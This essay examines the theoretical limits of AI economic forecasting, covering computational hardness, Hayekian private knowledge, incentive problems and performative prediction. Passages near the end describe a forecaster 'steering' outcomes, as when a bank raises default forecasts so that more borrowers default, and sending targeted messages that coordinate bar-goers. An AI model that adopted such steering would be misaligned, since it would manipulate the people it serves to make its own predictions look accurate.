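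Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Predicting a market is tractable in this sense if each doubling of the market's size makes the calculation take eight times as long. If each added firm doubles the time instead, the problem is intractable, and adding 100 firms multiplies the time by about 10³⁰.

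The problem class PPAD is defined by a puzzle called End of the Line. The puzzle consists of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it. A short program gives the neighbours of any point, but there are too many points to list. One known point has an arrow out and none in, so a line starts there. The line can't return to a point it has already passed, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find that end, or the start or end of any other line. If each point has a label of 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ points, and the line may run through a large share of them.

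PPAD contains every problem that a fast program can convert into this puzzle. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast program can also convert the puzzle into it. A fast method for one PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Researchers believe that no such method exists, mainly because nobody has found one in decades of searching, but they have no proof. Even a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture about hard problems, would not rule one out.

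John Nash proved in 1950 that every game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random among their moves. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved that finding one to a required accuracy is PPAD-complete. Nash's theorem rests on a result about fixed points, the points that a function does not move. For a function on a square, a computer can cut the square into tiny triangles and colour each corner one of three colours according to the direction the function moves it. A triangle with all three colours must lie near a fixed point. A path that passes from triangle to triangle, always across an edge with the same two colours, leads to such a triangle, and this path is the line in the puzzle.

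The first proofs applied only to games with at least three players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) extended the result to two-player games. Computers can still quickly solve two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Markets gave similar results. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2009) proved PPAD-completeness for markets in which people trade goods they already own. *Spending is not Easier than Trading* (Chen and Teng, 2009) did the same for Fisher markets, in which buyers arrive with fixed budgets. Both results hold for simple tastes. For example, a buyer might value the first ten loaves of bread at 2 each and the next ten at 1 each, regardless of how much cheese they have.

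The problem remains hard even if a rough answer is enough. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is PPAD-complete to find prices at which demand for every good is within a fixed fraction of its supply, for any fraction below 1/11 (about 9 per cent). Later work raised the threshold to 1/9. The original proof constructs a market that works like a computer circuit. Each good's price represents one value in the circuit, low for 0 and high for 1, and the buyers' tastes and budgets make the prices behave like logic gates, so finding the equilibrium prices also solves the circuit.

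Some markets are much easier to compute. Deligkas and colleagues list fast methods for markets in which each unit of a good is always worth the same to a buyer, and for those in which a rise in one good's price never reduces demand for another. A fast method also exists when the number of goods is fixed, however many buyers there are. Coarse-graining can therefore help here too, because a model that lumps all products into ten sectors avoids the hardness result. But such a model gives a price for metal parts in general, which is of limited use in predicting what will happen to one foundry.

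### Worst cases and typical cases

PPAD-completeness concerns worst cases. If PPAD-complete problems are as hard as researchers believe, no method is fast on every possible market. A method might still be fast on every market that has ever existed, because real buyers' tastes don't usually encode a circuit the way they do in the hardness proofs.

A standard way to test whether hard cases are rare exceptions is to make small random changes to a problem's numbers and see whether it becomes easy. The simplex method, a common tool for planning problems, can be very slow on specially built cases but is fast after such changes. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that very small changes don't make two-player games easy to solve unless randomized algorithms can solve every PPAD problem efficiently. Researchers had conjectured that larger changes would make the games easy, but *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player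 Nash Equilibria* (2020) refuted this by proving that the problem stays PPAD-complete even when the changes don't shrink as the game grows. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on the games' exact numbers. None of these proofs addresses whether real economies resemble these games.

### If no computer can find it

In a shorter article, also called *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou argue that if the fastest computers would need lifetimes of the universe to find an equilibrium, it is "ludicrous" to expect people to arrive at it in real life. A computer could in principle simulate a market, so if every market reached equilibrium quickly, simulating the market would be a fast way to find the equilibrium, and there is probably no fast way to do that.

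This argument is a stronger objection to using equilibrium as a forecast than to forecasting in general. If next year's prices won't be in equilibrium, a forecaster doesn't need to find the equilibrium and can instead simulate how firms and households actually behave. If a market does settle, finding one equilibrium may not be enough, because there can be several. Finding a Nash equilibrium with a chosen property, such as the highest total payoff, is NP-complete, which researchers consider even stronger evidence of difficulty.

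### A predictor inside the economy

An AI that forecasts an economy is part of it, because it uses electricity and chips and firms act on its answers. A complete simulation would have to include the computer running it, and therefore the simulation itself, and so on without end. The AI can avoid this by modelling itself roughly, for instance as a firm that buys a certain amount of power and places certain orders.

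David Wolpert proved a stricter limit in *Physical limits of inference* (2008) that holds under any laws of physics and for any computer, however powerful. He defines an inference device as anything that someone can set up to address a question and that then answers yes or no. Every such device has at least one question that it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. One example is whether its own answer will be "no", since both possible answers would be wrong. Wolpert also proved that if two devices can be set up independently, they can't both be guaranteed to infer each other's answers correctly. Otherwise, someone could set up the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which is impossible.

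Wolpert's theorem implies very little about approximate forecasts. Suppose a central bank wants to prove an AI wrong about whether inflation will exceed 2 per cent. It steers inflation to 1.9 per cent whenever the AI answers yes and to 2.1 per cent whenever the AI answers no. The AI will get that question wrong every time, but a forecast of 2 per cent would be off by only 0.1 percentage points.

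## Private information that no outside observer can measure

In the argument about computation, the forecaster had complete knowledge of today's economy, but the economist Friedrich Hayek thought nobody could ever have it. A foundry owner knows how long her savings would cover a lost contract, and a purchasing manager knows which supplier he would call if a delivery failed. No statistical office collects these facts. If Hayek was right that no outsider can, forecasts would still contain some error, no matter how intelligent the forecaster was.

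### Three claims in one essay

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not allocate resources sensibly, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices to show what these were worth. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. Hayek (1945) answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the board would lack the facts it needed. His argument contains three claims that people often conflate in later disputes.

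Economic knowledge is dispersed among a great many people. A shipper earns a living by knowing which cargo vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Such facts are easy to state, but they change daily. Statistics can't convey them, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision at hand.

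Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words. Hayek only hinted at this in 1945, when he remarked on how much people still have to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training. Later writers in his tradition made it central. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, gives the example of what people know about their own abilities and preferences.

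The remaining claim, also only implied in 1945, is that some knowledge is created when people make choices in a market. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, quotes an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone asked you, without any context, what you would pay for a can of sparkling water, you probably couldn't say. You find out at the airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or at a café after walking five miles on a hot day. If Kiesling is right, no survey could have recorded the figure in advance, because it didn't exist yet.

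More sensors and better records can bring dispersed facts together, and a machine can learn a tacit skill from examples, but neither method can reveal a fact that does not exist yet.

### Patterns and particulars

Hayek applied his argument to prediction in a 1964 essay, "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", and again in his 1974 Nobel lecture, "The Pretence of Knowledge". He held that in fields such as economics, science can often predict the general pattern of events but not the particular events.

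Hayek thought the hard part of planning an economy was finding out the facts to put into the planner's equations. Lange had written that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and Hayek agreed in the lecture that computing was the easy part. The PPAD results suggest that both men underestimated how hard the computing is, but Hayek's objection doesn't depend on its being easy. His example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but a spectator who knows only the rules can predict only the kinds of moves the players will make.

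He also explained why statistics about the parts may not be enough. In what the scientist Warren Weaver called unorganised complexity, it is enough to know how common each kind of element is. In organised complexity, the outcome also depends on how the elements are connected. The air in Sornette's office is unorganised, because swapping two molecules doesn't change the pressure. An economy is organised, because if two foundries swap customers, a different one may fail.

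Totals can still be steady. Hayek argued in 1945 that this is because people keep adjusting, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. He denied that it is because random changes cancel out, as they do among the 1,000 independent firms in the earlier example. If he was right, a forecaster could predict total metal output without knowing which foundry will take over an order, but the forecast would be wrong if no foundry could take it over.

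Hayek's division into patterns and particulars leaves out probabilities, which are most of what forecasters produce. A 60 per cent chance that one team will win is neither a pattern nor a definite prediction. A forecaster who could measure only the players' heart rates might improve that estimate without ever becoming certain. Hayek therefore gives a good reason to think that some forecasting error is unavoidable, but he doesn't show how much.

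*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's method, separates this shortage of data from a second obstacle, which is that a theory may be too incomplete to give a precise prediction even with all the data. A superintelligence could plausibly improve such a theory, but it could infer a missing fact only from related facts that it could observe.

### Reading prices instead of replacing them

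A planner who abolishes markets has to find another way to work out what everything is worth. In a market economy, prices already reflect much of what buyers and sellers know, and a forecaster can read them.

A carmaker that forecasts 500 sales and sells 490 cars has forecast well, whoever the buyers are. A planner needs to know much more, as Martinelli's account of planning shows. To match what a market does in a town of 1,000 people, the planner must give each person the car, or whatever else, that they would have chosen to buy, not just plan 500 cars of suitable kinds. The planner would even need to know that one resident's uncle is the local mechanic and would give her a discount.

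Some objections to planning by AI are therefore irrelevant to forecasting. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu calls "AI socialism" only a superficial critique of Hayek. Even if an AI could collect and process data as well as markets do, he argues, it would concentrate power dangerously. Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, and he used it to extract as much grain as possible. This is a strong reason not to put a planner in charge of an economy, but it would hold even if the planner's forecasts were perfect.

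Prices leave out information that a forecaster needs. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises either because a source of supply has gone or because someone has found a new use for the metal. He stresses that users don't need to know which, since they should use less tin either way. A forecaster does need to know, because tin output and mining jobs will fall if a mine has closed but grow if there is a new use. Forecasters can often identify the cause by measuring quantities as well as prices, since the amount of tin sold would fall in the first case and rise in the second.

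Many facts about a single firm have no price. A large company's share price reflects what investors think of its prospects, but a family-owned foundry with sixty employees has no traded shares. Prices therefore help least with the small, distant firms that the purchasing board in our example is worried about.

### Why people misreport

The AI in that example could ask the foundry whether losing the contract would ruin it. But the foundry wants to keep the contract, so it has a reason to say yes whether or not that is true. It has a reason to tell its bank the opposite. Davidson notes that Mises and Hayek left such incentives out of their argument.

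Suppose the AI believes that 30 per cent of such foundries would fail without the contract. If all foundries, fragile or healthy, say that they would fail, its estimate should stay at 30 per cent. If fragile foundries always said so but healthy ones did only half the time, hearing that answer should raise the estimate to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46 per cent. The AI's intelligence does not enter this calculation. It can learn from the answer only to the extent that the two kinds of foundry answer differently, so it has to find a question or a reward that makes them do so.

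Rewards for honesty can cost more than they are worth. Suppose a batch of castings is worth either 100 or 20 to a manufacturer, and costs a foundry either 0 or 80 to make, depending on whether it has spare metal and idle workers. Each firm knows only its own figure, and all four combinations are equally likely. The firms should trade unless the value is 20 and the cost is 80. The gains from trade in the other three cases are 100, 20 and 20, so the average gain over all four is 35.

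A mediator asks both firms for their figures and then decides whether they trade and who pays what. A manufacturer that values the castings at 20 gets them only when the foundry's cost is 0, which is half the time. Its average gain before payment is therefore 10, so it won't take part if its average payment is more than 10. A manufacturer that values the castings at 100 could claim to value them at 20. It would then get them half the time for an average payment of no more than 10, making an average profit of at least 40. It will report its true value only if doing so earns it at least as much on average as lying.

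The foundry can do the same. If its cost is 0, it could claim a cost of 80, sell half the time, and receive at least 40 on average, because a foundry whose cost really was 80 would refuse terms that paid less. So the mediator must leave each firm an average profit of at least 40 when it has the favourable figure, which is half the time. That averages 20 per firm, or 40 in total, but trade creates only 35 on average. Unless someone else pays the missing 5, no mediator can both get honest answers and complete every worthwhile trade.

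Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without money from an outsider, no procedure, whether haggling, an auction or a mediator, can guarantee that a buyer and a seller trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than it costs the seller. This holds regardless of the mediator's computing power. The theorem assumes that both parties care only about their average gain and are free to walk away, and that the buyer's private value and the seller's private cost are independent and can lie anywhere within two overlapping ranges.

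By the theorem, some worthwhile trades will fail, but not necessarily most of them. In the example, the firms don't need to report anything if the price is fixed at 80. A manufacturer with a value of 100 accepts that price, and so does the foundry, which breaks even if its cost is 80. The only worthwhile trade that fails is the one between a value of 20 and a cost of 0, so the firms gain 30 out of a possible 35 on average. Economists have shown that the loss shrinks quickly as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

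The theorem also does not limit what an observer can learn without asking, because it takes the mediator's initial beliefs as given. If other evidence made an AI 90 per cent sure that the castings were worth 100 to the manufacturer, trading at the fixed price of 80 would yield 54 of the possible 55 in expected gains.

### What behaviour gives away

Private facts affect people's actions, which others can often see. In some sealed-bid auctions, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If there are four bidders, and each one's private value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, then in equilibrium each bids three quarters of their value. An observer who sees a bid of 60 can therefore infer a value of 80. But the inference depends on the theory correctly describing how people bid. A cautious bidder who offers 90 per cent of their value would bid 60 for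 something worth about 67 to them. Bidders may also change their bids if they know someone is drawing such inferences.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It codifies local knowledge, turning what the person on the spot knows into data that a computer can copy and send, and it lets a central office process far more of that data. Computers can read old paper records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns that no person had noticed.

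Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say a distant headquarters with detailed sales data may now know local tastes better than a shopkeeper does. Their examples come from retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central system to forecast customer traffic and schedule when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 a system was generating each store's orders automatically.

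They also build a model of who should control a firm's assets. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination raises the value of a local manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value which a manager could realise alone. With two managers, central control is better whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, it is enough for coordination to raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent, though central control can also be better with a smaller gain. When there are N managers and headquarters can process the assets of only K of them, the condition becomes

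λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 managers, a capacity of 10 and the same α, the model guarantees that central control is better only if λ is above about 12. If AI raises the capacity to 100, a λ above about 1.2 is enough.

The formula shows how much processing capacity could matter, but the model assumes that local knowledge has become transferable and doesn't test whether AI can codify it. The model is also about who should make decisions rather than how well anyone can forecast.

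Walmart's tills record what its customers buy, and its systems moved that knowledge from the shops to headquarters, where it is still private. Codifying knowledge this way can therefore leave an outside forecaster with fewer people to ask, each with a lot of valuable data and good commercial reasons to withhold it. A government can get some of this data by compelling firms to report their sales for tax.

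Still, the dispersion of information seems to be mostly a temporary limit. Davidson retells a case from the historian Richard Langlois in which General Motors discovered, during a downturn in 1924, that it had no reliable data on the sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, quickly set up a system of dealer reports and hired another firm to supply figures on new registrations. Davidson takes this as evidence that planning inside a firm depends on information from outside markets. It is equally an example of dispersed facts becoming available once someone paid to collect them. The facts that stay out of reach are those that their holders can keep private and that have not yet affected anything an outsider can see.

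Tacit knowledge is an even weaker obstacle to forecasting. A planner may need a baker's feel for dough to give the baker sensible instructions, but a forecaster only needs to predict how many biscuits the shop will sell, and past sales may be enough for that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machine learning does worse on rare situations with little data and on highly unusual tastes. The failure of a particular foundry after it loses a particular customer is one such rare situation.

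### Facts that do not exist yet

Davidson's main objection is that AI learns only from the past, whereas market knowledge arises as people act. He supports it with a 2023 finding that language models cannot generalise beyond their training data, but the technology has changed a great deal since then. Human forecasters also have only the past to learn from. Davidson concedes that an AI with local weather data and past sales might forecast the demand for cold drinks.

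This concession covers much of what a forecaster needs. Suppose 40 per cent of the people who reach Kiesling's café on a hot day buy a can of water, and nothing anyone could observe beforehand separates buyers from non-buyers. For a single person, no forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting a 50 per cent chance. For 10,000 people who decide independently, the best forecast is 4,000 cans, and it will typically be off by about 49, or 1.2 per cent. The knowledge that Hayek says people create by choosing therefore severely limits forecasts of individual purchases but limits forecasts of totals very little. It limits totals more when people's decisions depend on one another.

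Martinelli gives a different reason why no AI could replace the market. He argues that entrepreneurs set themselves new goals, while an AI can only pursue goals that someone else has given it. That may not be true of every possible AI, and a forecaster only has to predict what entrepreneurs will do, not replace them. Prediction can still be hard, because nobody can fully describe next year's invention without already having invented it. A superintelligence might well think of it first, but inventing it would not be enough to know which company would bring it to market, or when.

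The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises a working paper in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI will lack the data to predict the outcomes of complex systems. Whether two people fall in love, for instance, might depend on the weather that morning or on something in their childhoods. He also cites the contest to predict the lives of the families whom Lundberg and colleagues later studied, in which 160 teams did only slightly better than chance. The contest used one set of survey answers, so its result doesn't limit what a forecaster with different data could predict. Sunstein accepts that AI may narrow the range of probabilities for some outcomes, but he expects that it won't do so meaningfully for others. He and the optimists therefore disagree mainly about which outcomes belong in each group, and his examples don't settle where the outcomes of firms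 belong.

An AI might learn a good deal about the foundry from outside. If the foundry has started to pay its own suppliers late, or has stopped advertising for staff, the AI could raise its estimate of the risk well above 30 per cent. But suppose the owner is 63 and would have to choose between putting her savings into the firm and retiring. If she has never thought about it, she doesn't know what she would do either, and will decide only when the letter cancelling the contract arrives. Until then, the AI can estimate how often owners in her position close their firms, and that may be the best forecast anyone could make, including her.

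## People who react to the forecast

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and that this would necessarily make the forecast wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). He illustrated the problem with an Arthur Conan Doyle story in which Sherlock Holmes flees London on a train to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. The train stops once, at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty may foresee that and go to Canterbury himself, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end.

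Unlike a weather forecast, an economic forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because the people it describes can react to it. A foundry owner who reads that her firm will probably close might give up sooner, or she might cut costs and survive.

### Published forecasts that come true

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) concluded in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public forecast could be right even though people react to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year.

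Imagine that a farm ministry forecasts the price of a tonne of potatoes after the harvest. If the forecast f is high, farmers plant more, and the larger crop brings the price p down:

p = 120 − 0.5f

If the ministry publishes 100, the price will be 70. If it corrects the forecast to 70, the price will be 85. In *Reflexive Prediction*, a later reply to a critic, Grunberg and Modigliani describe this endless chain of corrections as the original reason for thinking that correct public forecasts might be impossible. But if the ministry publishes 80, the price will be 120 − 80/2 = 80, and the forecast comes true. Even a ministry that knows nothing about the farmers will approach 80 if it publishes last year's price as its next forecast. Its forecasts will be 100, 70, 85, 77.5 and 81.25, with the distance from 80 halving each time.

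A forecast that stays correct after people react to it always exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds to the forecast without jumps. For example, if the forecast is that 0% of firms will invest next year, the true figure can't be lower, and if the forecast is 100%, the true figure can't be higher. If the true figure changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. For several quantities at once, Grunberg and Modigliani relied on a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a correct forecast exists but gives no quick way to find it.

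Farmers who react more strongly can make the correct forecast harder to find. With

p = 200 − 1.5f

a forecast of 80 again comes true. But a ministry that starts at 90 will see a price of 65, and if it then publishes 65, it will see 102.5. Its next correction will bring the price to 46.25. Each correction takes the forecast half as far again from 80 as the last one did. A ministry that thought about its failures could stop after the second. When it lowered the forecast by 25, the price rose by 37.5, so each point on the forecast takes 1.5 off the price, and solving f = 200 − 1.5f gives 80. This works only if the farmers' reaction follows a straight line and stays the same from year to year, but it shows that a forecaster who understands the reaction can escape the chain.

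The forecaster has to understand people's reaction well, however. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. Without this knowledge, the forecaster may never find the correct number, even if it exists. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a forecaster who knows the reaction exactly can correct for it in full. Otherwise the best forecast is generally biased, because a slightly wrong forecast may make the outcome less variable. For example, if each point on the forecast lowers the potato price by either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, a forecast of 80 will lead to a price of 96 or 64. A forecast of about 78.6 minimizes the average squared error, but the typical miss is still about 16.

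Some economies may have no correct public forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied trade under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. But Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts.

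All these difficulties disappear if the forecaster keeps the forecast secret and nobody acts on it. The farmers then plant what they would have planted anyway, and the ministry has only the ordinary problem of predicting them. But an AI can't help an overseer with a forecast that nobody sees. If it tells a purchasing board that steel will become more expensive, and the board buys early, the forecast affects the price even though only the board has read it.

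### Forecasts that create their own outcome

People sometimes react in a way that makes a forecast more accurate. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. The potato farmers are hermits, since each wants to plant when others don't. Depositors who fear a bank run are trackers, since each wants to withdraw only if others will. If all the depositors believe a forecast, whether of a run or of calm, they will act in the way that makes it come true.

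A public forecast may come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, because people react to it. If a bank's depositors trusted an intelligent AI, it could see that a public forecast of either failure or survival would come true. Its choice between them would decide whether the bank survived, so its accuracy would not be evidence that it had discovered anything about the bank.

Economic theories can have the same effect. The Black–Scholes–Merton model is a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a set price. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who concluded that the model "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

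### When the reaction jumps

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, poses a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people would like to go, but the bar is pleasant only if no more than about 60 turn up, so each person goes only if they expect 60 or fewer. If everyone believes a published forecast, all 100 will go when it is 60 or lower, and nobody will go when it is higher. No single number can therefore be correct, and the closest, 60, is off by 40. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument fails here because attendance jumps from 100 to 0 as the forecast passes 60.

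In Arthur's own version, nobody publishes a forecast. Each person has several rules of thumb, such as expecting the same crowd as last week, and uses the one that has recently worked best. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), he supposes that for some time 70 per cent of the rules predict more than 60 people. Only about 30 people would then turn up, which would discredit those rules and favour the ones that had predicted about 30. In *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem*, Arthur found that individual beliefs never settle but collectively form a stable pattern. An outside observer could therefore learn something about typical attendance even though the people who want to go can't agree on what to expect.

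The result depends heavily on everyone having the same limit. If the limits of the 100 people ranged evenly from 0 to 100, a published forecast of 50 would bring in about 50 people. Differences between people probably smooth out many jumps in a large economy, but large organisations with fixed thresholds can still cause jumps, for instance when a bank calls in every loan to firms below a certain credit rating.

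A forecaster who understood the customers well could also give them different messages instead of publishing a single number. It could tell 60 of them that they would find 60 people at the bar, and tell each of the other 40 that if they went too, they would be the sixty-first. Each message would be true, and exactly 60 people would go. But the forecaster would be coordinating the customers as well as predicting what they would do. A forecaster that stayed silent and knew everyone's rules of thumb could calculate how many would go.

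### When people react to the policy

People react to policies whether or not anybody publishes a forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to past data can mislead a government that uses it to choose a new policy, because people will respond to the policy by changing the behaviour the model relies on. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, sees the same central problem in the Lucas critique and in Morgenstern's argument.

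Suppose a country usually has 2 per cent inflation and 5 per cent unemployment. Unions and employers agree wages in advance, expecting prices to rise by 2 per cent. In years when prices unexpectedly rise by 4 per cent, wages are low relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls to 4 per cent. A forecaster who fits a line to these figures will conclude that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point.

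The government then announces that it will aim for 4 per cent inflation every year, and the model predicts that unemployment will stay at 4 per cent. But the unions now expect 4 per cent inflation and ask for higher wages to match. Labour is no longer cheap, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. The old data recorded the effect of unexpected inflation, but the new policy led the unions to expect it.

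A forecaster could have avoided this error by understanding the unions better. Secrecy or staying out of markets wouldn't have helped, because the unions were reacting to the policy, not the forecast. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and how they form expectations, and work out from that how they would respond to an untried policy. His critique shows that a long and accurate record may be of little use for a conditional forecast, but it doesn't set a minimum error for every forecaster, since a superintelligence might model people far better than economists can.

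In the purchasing example, the AI's data on past suppliers may be a fair guide to what happens if it drops one. But suppose the board lets it drop every supplier that delivers late twice. Once the suppliers learned of this rule, some might keep more stock and others refuse urgent orders. Neither response would appear in the AI's data if the manufacturer had never had such a rule.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

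Machine-learning systems influence their own data when people act on their predictions. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such cases, in which the distribution of outcomes depends on the model in use.

"Performative Prediction" defines two kinds of good model. A model is performatively stable if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces itself. The two can differ, as a version of the paper's own example shows. Suppose a risky borrower's chance of default is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75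 per cent is stable, because the chance of default is then 70 + 5 = 75 per cent. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875. If the bank instead forecasts 83.3 per cent, the chance of default rises only to 76.7 per cent, so the forecast is too high. But this forecast is performatively optimal, with a slightly better expected score of 0.1833, because default has become more nearly certain.

A forecaster can reduce its error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the world better as it is, and steering means pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Here, raising the forecast from 75 to 83.3 per cent adds 0.007 to the bank's error through worse fit but removes 0.011 through steering, because more of its customers default.

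Firms usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues proved when this leads to a stable model. Let θ be the model's parameters, θ₀ their starting values, θₖ their values after k rounds of retraining and θ* the stable ones. Then

‖θₖ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖

The sensitivity ε measures how far the distribution of outcomes moves for each unit of change in the model. β measures how quickly the slope of the error changes when the data or the model changes, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. Retraining always converges if ε is less than γ/β, because each round then brings the model closer to the stable one.

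For the potato price and squared error, β and γ are equal, so ε must be less than 1. ε was 0.5 in the market where each correction halved the error, and 1.5 in the market where the errors grew. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that if any of their conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, so successive forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, much as at El Farol.

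Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) later relaxed the condition in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proving that retraining converges for more problems if it also uses data from earlier models. In the market with the strong reaction, the ministry could publish the average of the last two prices. After seeing 65 and 102.5, it would forecast 83.75, and after more swings it would settle near 80. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that even when retraining converges, it needs infinitely many rounds to reach the stable model exactly, so in practice people stop when the changes become small.

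A stable model can still predict poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where retraining converges to a unique stable model that has the largest error of any model available. Finding the optimal model requires much stricter assumptions, and according to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), most researchers have focused on stability instead.

In a 2025 paper, Perdomo proved that a forecaster who may choose among forecasts at random can always learn to be calibrated, even if people don't react smoothly to the forecast. At El Farol, the forecaster could publish 60 six times in ten and 61 four times in ten. If all 100 people went when the forecast was 60 and nobody went when it was 61, average attendance would be 60 and the average forecast 60.4. Anyone who treats 60 and 61 as nearly the same forecast would find the forecasts almost exactly right on average, but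 every week they would be wrong by 40 or 61 people. Perdomo acknowledges this weakness and proves that a forecaster can pass every such test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

His method also needs many rounds of experience. After 300 rounds, it guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the average gap between forecasts and outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 0.4, and that figure leaves out one further source of error. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would take nearly half a million rounds. These are worst-case figures and the actual gap may be much smaller, but the method suits a bank with millions of borrowers better than a ministry that gets four growth figures a year. It also assumes that people always react to a given forecast in the same way.

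A forecaster may not notice that its forecasts are going wrong. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasters that learn from a sample, such as the users of an app, to predict a wider population. In the worst case, the users react in ways that make the forecasts come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false. For instance, an AI might tell the shops that subscribe to it that their sales will rise. Those shops order more stock and take customers from other shops, so the forecast looks accurate in the subscribers' data while sales elsewhere fall. The paper also finds that the more a forecaster changes the world, the less it can learn from the data.

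These learning results assume that a forecaster can discover how people react only by issuing forecasts and watching. An AI that already understood those reactions could calculate the stable forecast without retraining. If nobody acted on an AI's forecasts, ε would be zero and the AI would face an ordinary learning problem.

### Players who try to predict each other

Morgenstern returned to the problem of Holmes and Moriarty in 1944, when he and John von Neumann showed that each man should choose at random with fixed odds. Given the values they assigned to escape and capture, Moriarty should go to Dover and Holmes should get off at Canterbury, each with a probability of 60 per cent. Each can then predict the other's odds correctly, but not his actual choice. To work out those odds, each has to know how much the other cares about every outcome.

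In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Dean Foster and Peyton Young study players who lack that knowledge. They use the game of matching pennies, in which two players, A and B, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, both players should choose heads half the time, and both can know this.

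In another version of the game, the prize depends on how the coins land. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play every day, and each knows only their own tastes. Foster and Young ask each player only to estimate roughly the probability with which the other intends to play heads, not to predict the other's actual moves.

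B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, so A expects tails next and will play tails. If B is also good at predicting, she will foresee this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong. At least one prediction is wrong whenever both players have settled on a definite move, because A always wants to match and B always wants to differ. For both predictions to be good, at least one player must intend to choose at random.

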